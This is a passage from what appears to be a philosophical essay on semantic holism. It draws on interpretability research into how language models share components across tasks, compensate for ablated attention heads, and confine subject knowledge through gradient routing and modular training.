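| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Components recur from one example to the next but aren't specific to a task. Neurons are, but they rarely recur. Li and Subramani also tested features in one model, Gemma 2 2B. The features were about as specific as neurons and recurred somewhat more often, with an average reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neurons. Component reuse was at least 91% on every task.

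Circuits for different tasks share components partly because they draw on the same small set of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and under EAP-IG an average of 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Circuits that each contain most of the same 26 blocks must overlap, whatever the tasks. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the gaps in the Llama and Qwen models were between −1.0 and 1.1.

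Addition is an exception. Li and Subramani removed the components that appeared in the circuit for every addition example but not in the circuit for every example of another task. The model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a task can have a specific set of components, even if most tasks don't seem to.

The two methods also identify different parts for the same circuit, with an overlap of only 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for components. Both methods show the contrast between components and neurons, so that contrast is more trustworthy than any particular list of parts.

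In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits found with EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose functions Li and Subramani didn't analyse. The other three were attention heads. One attends mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, which is often a sign that a head is contributing little. Another attends to the digits in addition problems, to "true" and "false" in Boolean ones, and to the names in the name task. It seems to pick out whatever the current task is about, so it is hard to assign it any content of its own.

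### One head, two jobs

A list of shared heads doesn't show whether each head does the same thing in every task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this directly in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using prompts that state three facts about made-up names. Fact 1 might be that Perepoda has a connection to Botageto, and Fact 2 that Botageto has no connection to Kubeluso. One task is to state whether the connection in Fact 1 is present, and the other is to do this for Fact 2.

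To compare the tasks without changing the prompt, researchers calculated the average difference between a model's early activations under the two instructions. When they added this difference to a run that asked about Fact 1, the model answered about Fact 2. They also did the reverse. The switch worked on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers, in both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B.

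Mohapatra and Bassett then tested whether the same heads still responded to the same facts. They measured how much a head's output changed when a connection went from absent to present, as a share of the head's response to all three facts. The heads went from tracking one fact to tracking another. After the switch to Fact 2, that fact's share rose by 78.9 percentage points in one Gemma head and 97.1 in a later one, and by 68.7 and 91.8 points in Qwen.

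Their effects on later parts of the model changed too. Mohapatra and Bassett slightly changed the output of three heads, one at a time, and recorded the responses further on, which gave six numbers for each task. The switch moved these numbers toward the pattern the model shows when the prompt asks the other question, reducing the squared distance to that pattern by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

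Results were less even in a further test, which used measurements from either the current task or an average over both tasks to predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Using the current task's measurements instead of the average reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. Restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2% of the shift in the model's answer, so neither head is responsible for much of the switch.

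A change in a head's role doesn't imply that any word has changed its meaning. "Present" surely means the same in a question about Fact 1 as in a question about Fact 2, and the made-up names have no established meaning to change. The question only directs the model to a different sentence, so this kind of instability wouldn't support a view like Bilgrami's.

Other work finds that heads vary less when only the style of the prompt changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that help a model represent its current task. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for two styles of prompt, and these shared heads produced the same outputs for both. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and a head they shared often produced a different output for each task.

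### Does reuse carry over to new settings?

Reuse in one setting does not reliably predict reuse in another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a small Pythia model long strings of the letters B and C. They looked for heads through which the balance of letters affected the model's preference between two arbitrary answers, "various" and "successful". Ablating these heads removed 77% of the corresponding effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Of 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words, only 6% met the paper's standard for strong reuse.

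Li and colleagues then tried a task in ordinary English. The model read sixteen reports, some implying that an item was open and the rest that it was closed, and had to answer whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen with the letter strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen with English reports. So the two tasks partly rely on the same heads. But Li and colleagues can't tell whether these heads weigh evidence or just help to write "yes" or "no", in which case the tasks would share only a way of answering.

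### Different parts, same computation

Different heads can also do the same job in different tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for names with the ten most important for colours in larger versions of GPT-2. The two sets had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for names played the same role in the colour task, even though they weren't among the most important heads there. A larger network has more ways to compute an answer, so it can repeat a procedure without relying on exactly the same heads.

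Even a single task can yield circuits that look specialised when they are not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for repeating a sequence of tokens, some found with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest of five models, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules, so they can detect at least some specialisation.

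Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found something similar across subjects. They asked a Qwen model to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through weekdays, months, musical notes and other repeating series. The circuits for different series shared few neurons, with a median overlap of 0.122. For example, they then silenced the weekday neurons while the model answered a question about months, and filled them with activations from a question about weekdays. The answer recovered much better when both questions asked for the same move, such as two steps forwards, than when the moves differed. The difference was 0.651 of the loss that silencing the neurons had caused.

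This test makes sense only if silencing the weekday neurons worsens the answer about months, and Desai and Pendharkar excluded cases where silencing them made almost no difference. Neurons outside a task's circuit can therefore contribute to the task.

### Why neurons look specialised and components do not

Han and colleagues found neurons specialised for language and for different kinds of reasoning. Much of the apparent conflict with Li and Subramani's results comes from comparing individual neurons with whole MLP blocks. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could share every block while using entirely different neurons in each. Setting a block to zero silences all its neurons, so it would harm both tasks even if no single neuron served both.

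How much sharing researchers find also depends on the threshold for selecting neurons. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, whereas Li and Subramani kept the top 10% for each example. When Li and Subramani raised this to 30%, the specificity gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 points to 18.1. The amount of sharing also varies by model. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports that at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared across seven tasks in two Gemma models, but in GPT-OSS-20B the neurons for one task hardly overlapped with those for the others. After the neurons shared by all the tasks were removed, neurons that mattered for particular tasks remained.

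The two studies also combine results across prompts differently. Han and colleagues add up a neuron's scores over a whole task, while Li and Subramani count how many prompts it is important for. A neuron that scores 5 on ten prompts out of a hundred and 0 on the rest has a higher total than one that scores 0.4 on all hundred (50 against 40), but it could be in the circuits for at most ten of the prompts, far fewer than half. Han and colleagues' specialised neurons might therefore include many that matter for only a few prompts each.

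Finally, the two studies used different tasks. Han and colleagues compared four broad domains, but three of Li and Subramani's six tasks are multiple-choice tests, in which the model has to find the right option and produce its letter. Such tasks could share components because of their format, even if their questions had nothing in common.

### Shared machinery or shared meaning?

The mover heads illustrate why reuse is weak evidence about meaning. They help to copy "Mary" in one task and "blue" in another, so damaging them would harm both answers. But a person can understand "Mary" without understanding "blue", and the heads give us no reason to think the model is different. Two answers can depend on the same component without the meaning of either word depending on the other. Parts that serve every task are better described as shared machinery, and finding them doesn't support global holism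 about the model's words.

Shared machinery doesn't refute local holism either, but a local holist has to look beyond the parts that everything uses. She would expect related contents to share more of the remaining parts than unrelated contents do.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, come closest to testing this. A sentence in the prompt stating that the capital of Japan is Tokyo makes a model more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. For 19 relations in four families, including part–whole relations (wheel and car) and taxonomic ones, Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for sets of 80 heads whose removal reduces this kind of mistake. They scored each set by its recovery, which is 1 if removing the heads exactly undoes the harm done by the misleading sentence and more than 1 if it overshoots.

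Most of the effect came from shared heads. When Zheng and Shi tested heads on a relation, those found with a mixture of all the relations had an average recovery of 1.464, slightly more than the 1.404 for those found with that relation itself. Heads that turned up in few of the searches achieved only 0.082. But relatedness still made a difference. Compared with the average set of heads tested on the same relation, heads found with that relation scored 0.512 higher, those found with another relation in its family 0.069 higher, and those found with relations from other families 0.054 lower.

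A local holist would hope for this graded pattern, although belonging to the same family has a small effect. The families also group word pairs by relation rather than by subject. "Wheel" and "car" are in the same family as any other part and whole, whatever the topic, whereas "mass" and "force" belong together because of their subject matter.

Researchers have to vary meaning and procedure separately to find out which one circuit sharing follows. Existing results mostly favour procedure. The circuits a model uses to copy names and to copy colours overlap heavily, although the subjects are unrelated. In Desai and Pendharkar's experiment, activations from a question about weekdays helped the model answer a question about months when both questions required the same move, and helped much less when the moves differed.

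Arithmetic is harder to classify. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that a model almost always fails on a problem written in words if it doesn't use the circuit it uses for digits, though using that circuit doesn't guarantee success. "86 + 15" and "eighty-six plus fifteen" have the same meaning, but they also call for the same procedure, so either could explain why the model reuses the circuit.

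An inferentialist might object that for some words the procedure is the meaning. Dummett explained "and" by rules that apply to sentences on any subject. If a model used the same parts for "after" in "two days after Wednesday" and "two months after March", that might be what grasping "after" requires. The objection is fair for words that apply to every subject, and it makes shared parts more interesting to study for these words than for "squirrel". But copying helps a model produce answers containing any word, and it isn't part of what any particular word means.

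### Stability of what?

So far, researchers have found stability mainly in whole components and specificity mainly in neurons. Arora and colleagues found a single "say a capital" neuron that may be a rare case of both.

But the low reuse of neurons may be less damaging than it looks. If different contents have different parts, a science question about magnets should use different neurons from one about frogs, even though the task is the same. Li and Subramani's results on features in the name task fit this idea. Removing the features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

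Boolean logic is harder to explain this way. Its prompts use only a handful of words, so the same neurons should recur, but in Gemma 2 2B they mostly didn't. Li and Subramani varied the words within each task, so they didn't test whether a word like "magnet" uses the same neurons when it appears in different tasks.

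## What does it show that a network compensates when a part is removed?

Two tasks can share a head, and several parts can also do the same job. When a researcher removes some of those parts, others make up for much of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. This complicates most of the evidence from networks, because ablation measures a part's importance by what goes wrong without it.

### Three heads removed, little lost

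The best-studied case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called the name movers, do most of the copying. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by 2.57 on average. When they set the outputs of all three name movers to zero, this margin fell by only 0.28.

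Much of the compensation comes from eight other heads, called backup name movers. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin. The columns don't add up to the whole margin because other parts of the model contribute too.

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

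The backups restore about 1.1 of the 2.5 that the model loses. The other heads restore slightly more, because as a group they go from opposing the right answer to supporting it. So the backups account for only about half of the compensation, even in the case they are best known for.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the backups while checking that they hadn't missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all the known name movers with averages, and the margin fell by only 5%. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

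But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the middle layers, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the score the leading answer had lost. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less after the removal.

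Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text. Repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that Rushing and Nanda doubted it had a single explanation. Some of it happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

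### Heads that matter only when others are gone

To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare what a head does before and after they remove a chosen set of other heads, such as the three name movers:

1. Remove the candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Put it back, and remove the chosen set instead.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
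4. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

The score is therefore

score = size of the head's effect without the chosen set − size of its effect with the set in place

The method measures the size of an effect from the logits of all tokens, with more weight on the probable ones, so it doesn't require a specified correct answer.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be found by examining each head separately in the intact model. Their proof uses a construction like the following. Suppose a model has a main head M, a backup B and an irrelevant head N, and that its margin is

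margin = 4 × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*]

Here *m* is 1 if M is present and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is defined the same way for B. N doesn't appear in the formula because it has no effect.

| Removed | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| N | 4 | 0 |
| M and N | 4 | 0 |
| M and B | 0 | 4 |

As long as M is present, removing either B or N has no effect. Slightly changing B's activation has no effect either, so attribution patching would also fail to distinguish B from N. Their effects differ only when M is removed.

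The interaction between two heads is the loss from removing both, minus the losses from removing each alone. For M and B it is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, and for M and N it is 0. Larger groups can have interactions that don't show up in any pair. If two main heads and a backup could each supply the answer alone, removing any two would cause no loss and removing all three would cause a loss of 4, so the trio would have an interaction of 4 even though every pair had an interaction of 0. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a head's effect when the chosen set is removed equals the sum of all the interactions that link the head to members of the set. In the example with three heads, removing both main heads raises the backup's effect from 0 to 4, so this single comparison detects the three-way interaction that testing every pair would miss.

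The results for the real heads are less tidy. Removing the three name movers lowers performance by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 0.72.

### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by this score. They judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Their score's AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient method applied to the intact model and 0.5 for guessing, but only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight.

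They then checked whether removing any three heads would give the same ranking. From 5,000 random trios, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, shift in the model's output, and depth in the network. When they removed these trios instead, the AUC averaged about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

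Gong and colleagues also tested whether the high-scoring heads do some of the repairing. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so that the heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they did the same with eight random heads.

Backups are easier to find than the proof suggests. The proof covers only what a researcher can learn about each head separately, and comparing heads reveals more. Gong and colleagues identified backups with an AUC of 0.93, without removing anything, by looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers.

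The method also performs less well outside this circuit. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head repaired. In eight other models, removing the heads it picked did more harm than removing random ones. But in three of the eight, removing the next strongest heads of the same kind did even more harm.

### Does removal switch anything on?

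Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that later parts of the network were already counteracting the part that the researcher removed, and that they stop when it is gone. They therefore think it is a mistake to describe the later parts as dormant backups. In a simple case that Rushing and Nanda had described, one part adds *x* to a token's score, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first part lowers the score by only 0.3*x*, because the subtraction stops too.

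Deletion can't show whether a compensating part switches on or was responding all along, because it gives only one point of comparison. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of a signal. They asked four open chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

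They describe any change to a core neuron as a dose, written λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation it would have on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Then an activation of 4 is a dose of 0, and ablating the neuron by setting its activation to 0 is a dose of −2. A researcher who ablates the neuron this way to remove its signal instead gives the model a stronger sign of falsehood than the false statement would.

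At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later part contributed to the verdict. They did so by swapping the part's activation for the one it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed correspondingly, and seeing how far the margin fell. They propose that this contribution, E, follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the core. They call a part with a negative γ a counterweight and a part with a positive γ a relay. If own is −0.2 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes −0.7 in the intact model, −0.2 when the core's signal is removed, and +0.3 when that signal is reversed. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might think the part's role had changed, although it followed the same rule throughout.

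Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted results at two doses in between, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The 68 parts were counted because they respond to the core, but a part could pass that test without responding in a straight line. The researchers had also picked the 81 parts because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

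They then turned to GPT-2 small and took two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads in the circuit that the core could affect, seven fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of them are backup name movers. But the strongest counterweight is a head that lowers the score of whatever name the model is about to produce. Its slope is −0.89, while the next strongest has a slope of −0.13.

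### What would settle the dispute

The two accounts are closer than they seem. In the example with M and B, if M runs at half strength (*m* = 0.5), removing B causes a drop of 2. As *m* falls from 1 to 0, the drop from removing B grows linearly from 0 to 4. A perfectly dormant backup can therefore follow the dose law, with a negative slope. A head with a negative slope may push against the right answer or support it less than it could.

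One real disagreement is over whether backups respond gradually or only once the damage passes some threshold. Gong and colleagues' own data favour a gradual response. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured the effect of also removing a backup. The effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, close to a straight line. However, these figures are averages over many prompts and eight heads, and they could rise smoothly even if each head switched on suddenly, at a point that varied across heads and prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also admit that their intermediate doses don't establish that the relationship is a straight line, and that a slight curve fits them better. Measuring one head on one prompt at many doses would be a better test.

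The accounts also differ on what the compensating parts were doing before the removal. The backups in GPT-2 small support "Mary" even in the intact model, and removing them lowers the margin, so it is misleading to say that they opposed the answer until the name movers were removed. That description does fit the head that lowers the score of the leading name.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tried to separate these effects in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to copying the name, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin:

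- 0.32 came from heads that suppress the leading name and now suppressed it less.
- 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLP blocks.
- The remaining 0.14 came from the rescaling of the stream.

The suppressing heads had lowered the margin by only 0.41, so eliminating their effect could not have restored 0.97. But 0.51 is a net change, and some of it could come from other parts that lowered the margin less than before. To find out how much came from parts raising the margin more than before, a researcher would have to sort the parts that contributed to the change by whether they raised or lowered the margin in the intact model. For now, it seems likely that some parts stop lowering the margin and others raise it more.

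Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may be available because each layer revises a provisional answer in the residual stream. A later head that can copy names would then do so if no earlier head already had. They found that the backups copy names in some ordinary text, with nothing removed. The backups also started copying names when given the version of the stream that the name movers receive. If this explanation is right, a backup needs no special response to damage, because removing a name mover just leaves the name uncopied.

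Self-repair may matter less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from models in the Pythia family to reduce each model's margin by 0.5 if nothing compensated. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55, more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion restored only about 0.12.

### Redundancy is not holism

A network can compensate for a removed part without being the thoroughly connected web that global holists describe, because several parts may carry the same role. Global holism is a claim about the roles themselves, not about how many parts carry each one. Suppose a program stores the rule that an uncle is a parent's brother in three files and uses whichever one it can read. Deleting one file changes nothing, and the program's word "uncle" depends on "parent" and "brother" however many files store the rule.

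The components that carry out one role may also have others. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports this for the name mover heads. Components and roles therefore need not match one to one, even if the roles are quite separate.

Redundancy does make it harder to see how far a cluster extends. If Gong and colleagues remove the three name movers and eight backups one at a time, the eleven losses add up to 0.67, an average of about 0.06. Removing them together produces a loss almost twice that total. A researcher who tested heads singly and ignored any loss below 0.1 could miss most of the group. The boundary she draws depends on how she intervenes as well as on her choice of cut-off, which was already a problem for the graded local holist.

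Wang and colleagues found this problem in their own circuit. Its 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's margin, which suggests that little was missing. But a good circuit should also respond as the whole model does when both lose the same heads. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would break this match, and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original margin.

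On the view that Block credits to Lewis, any two of three inferences are enough for a word to mean *if*, so removing any one leaves the meaning intact. Someone who tested the inferences one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, and might take this as support for atomism. She would have to remove two at once to discover that the meaning depends on them as a group. Single ablations of a network's parts are biased towards atomism in the same way.

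Testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set of heads they already know to be important. A researcher studying a less familiar circuit would first have to find such a set.

Self-repair can also make evidence of specificity look stronger than it is. If a model still answers questions about frogs after a researcher removes its neurons for magnets, the two subjects may be separate, or the answers may survive only because other neurons compensated. To rule out compensation, she would have to remove those neurons as well.

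### Why the backups favour local dependence

Despite these problems, the fact that only certain parts act as backups is evidence that not everything depends on everything else. If every head in GPT-2 small could stand in for every other, it would hardly matter which three heads a researcher removed. Gong and colleagues' matched trios show that it matters a great deal. In examples from McGrath and colleagues, one later attention layer also compensated for a missing one while the other attention layers hardly changed.

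Removing the name movers together with their known backups also had a fairly small effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. The predictions changed by 0.09 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, compared with 0.24 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and eight random heads in place of the backups.

A graded local holist might also hope that removing closely related heads would activate some of the same backups. The evidence is mixed. Gong and colleagues removed two other groups of heads from the same circuit. Removing the heads that mark "John" as a name to ignore gave an AUC of 0.69 for the known backups. Removing the induction heads, which help detect that "John" occurs twice, gave 0.36, worse than guessing.

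All of this concerns heads that copy names, not what the names mean. To learn about meaning, a researcher could remove the neurons that take a model from "sapphire" to "gem" and see which parts compensate. Further copies of the same link would show redundancy. Neurons for "mineral" and "jewel", from which the model could still infer that a sapphire is a gem, would show related contents supporting one another, as a local holist expects.

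## Can one body of knowledge be removed while the rest keeps working?

A researcher can remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as biology, rather than a few heads or neurons, and see whether the model still writes well about history. This is a cruder test of separability, but if whole subjects can't be separated, there is little hope of separating anything as small as "sapphire" and "gem".

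A model could pass the test because ordinary training happened to keep its subjects apart, as seems to be the case with the neurons Han and colleagues found for language and reasoning. It could also pass because engineers designed the training to keep one subject apart. Designed separation shows what is possible and has so far given cleaner results, but only unplanned separation shows how ordinary models are organised.

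Most engineers who impose separation want to restrict dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, to vetted users. The obvious method is to filter texts on that subject out of the training data. But each version of the model then requires its own training run, and the model learns from any text the filter misses.

### Routing a single word

Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control where these adjustments happen. Researchers choose some data and a part of the network, then block the adjustments the data would make to the rest of the network.

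In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters so that it learned to predict the token "California" only through one chosen dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. They then listed the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension. "California" came first, as intended, but the top ten also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. This result gives local holism some support, although most of the neighbours are just other states, and a person can understand "California" without understanding "Oregon".

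Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once one part of the network has learned something useful for related texts, it helps to predict those texts too, so other parts are less likely to learn the same thing. In a larger model, they routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to a reserved group of neurons. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on biology. The damage became specific to biology only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two biology examples, which left the loss 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology. The biology figure was almost as high when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had absorbed more than the chosen words.

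### Confining biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and tried to confine what it learned about biology:

1. In every layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.
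2. When the model reads a biology article, use the whole network to predict the text, but adjust only the reserved parameters.
3. For a random tenth of the other articles, set the reserved parameters to zero while the model reads, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on the remaining articles, which may contain some biology that the labels missed.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

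They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed the losses as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means a model trained normally on all the data could have predicted the text equally well with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
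|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The penalties are negative because the training time saved by filtering went to other subjects. The masked model lost biology broadly, predicting many words worse rather than a few words terribly. It also needed training on 92 million tokens of biology to match the ordinary model, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. By contrast, some methods for removing knowledge after training appear only to hide it, since a little further training brings it back.

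The penalties in the first row shrink with distance from biology, as a graded local holist would predict. But the weak filter shows that the penalty for medicine and its neighbours is only 7% when a model is never trained on the biology articles. Much of the remaining damage probably comes from absorption, where knowledge from medical articles is stored in the reserved parameters and removed with them. The 38% penalty may therefore reflect where the model stored medical knowledge more than how much medicine depends on biology.

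Strict confinement also kept the model from learning biology well, which the table doesn't show. The model's penalty on biology was 85% even before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more neurons for biology and let biology articles adjust some shared parameters, including the tokens' starting vectors. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell whether the model learned biology better because it had more neurons for the subject or because biology articles could adjust parameters shared with other subjects.

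The other experiment removed Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. This separation is unsurprising, since millions of people speak one language without the other, but the experiment shows how strong absorption can be. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label in one test. A filter would have let all of it through, yet the model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens.

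### Stories without aliens

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge of several subjects within one model. They added a small module for each subject to every MLP block, alongside a core that is always active. Training on texts about a subject always updated its module and sometimes the core too.

The first test used children's stories, with modules for four of 48 topics. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module was off, Samuel looked out of the window and saw tiny robots working in the fields. The second story has no aliens but is as coherent as the first.

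Roland and colleagues scored their model on each topic by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. With only the alien module on, the model scored 0.99 on alien stories. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model never trained on such stories. These scores are well above zero because continuing a story about a deadline mostly takes ordinary English, which the core still provides. The model scored 0.94 on the 44 topics without modules, so the separation reduced performance on them only slightly.

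The core was essential. In an older design without one, each module had to learn basic English from its own few texts, and the alien module by itself produced phrases like "the object seemed to real". A subject can be separable from other subjects and still depend on the language in general.

The method also worked for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

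Engineers can separate one body of knowledge from the rest even after a model has been trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts to mixture-of-experts models, trained them to take over hazardous knowledge from the existing experts, and then deleted the new experts. In one Qwen model, accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell by 48.4 points, while accuracy on general exam questions changed by less than 3 points. Some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original parameters, and Jin and colleagues had to suppress it separately.

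### Keeping a quarter of the experts

All these methods remove one subject and check the others. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the parts of a model that serve one subject and discarding most of the rest. Each layer of its mixture-of-experts model contains 128 experts, one of which is always active. In a standard model, the router chooses among the others separately for each token. In EMO, the router first averages its scores for the experts over a whole document and picks a pool, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random, so the model learns to work with few experts or many.

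Wang and colleagues use no subject labels and rely only on the fact that a document usually covers one subject. They trained the model on a trillion tokens, then tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. For each subject, they kept the experts that the router favoured on sample questions and deleted the others. They also tested a standard model trained with document pools only in a short final stage.

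| Experts kept | Pools throughout training | Pools only in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

Keeping only a quarter of EMO's experts lowered its score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the score of a standard model without pools by roughly 10 and 15 points, which left it little better than guessing. The full EMO model scored at most 1.9 points below the standard one on any of five sets of tests.

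EMO's training imposes only part of the separation. It restricts each document to a limited pool of experts, but doesn't determine which documents will share experts. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, they found groups for health, American politics, and reviews of films and music. In the standard model, the groups were categories such as prepositions and proper names. So ordinary training had sorted tokens more by grammar than by subject, at least at the level of whole experts, though the neurons inside the experts might still specialise by subject.

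### Is a quarter of the experts a language?

An EMO model that has kept only its mathematics experts looks rather like the fragment of a language that, in Dummett's view, could be an entire language. In a version trained on less text, small sets of experts did badly on a category of miscellaneous questions, worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. We would expect this of a fragment, since people whose language covered only one narrow subject would also do badly on such questions.

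But Wang and colleagues delete only experts that the router chooses between. The attention heads, the tokens' starting vectors and the expert that is always active remain, and these were all trained on texts about every subject. The mathematics experts might be useless without these shared parts, just as the alien module was nearly useless without a core, whereas Dummett's farmers rely only on their own small language.

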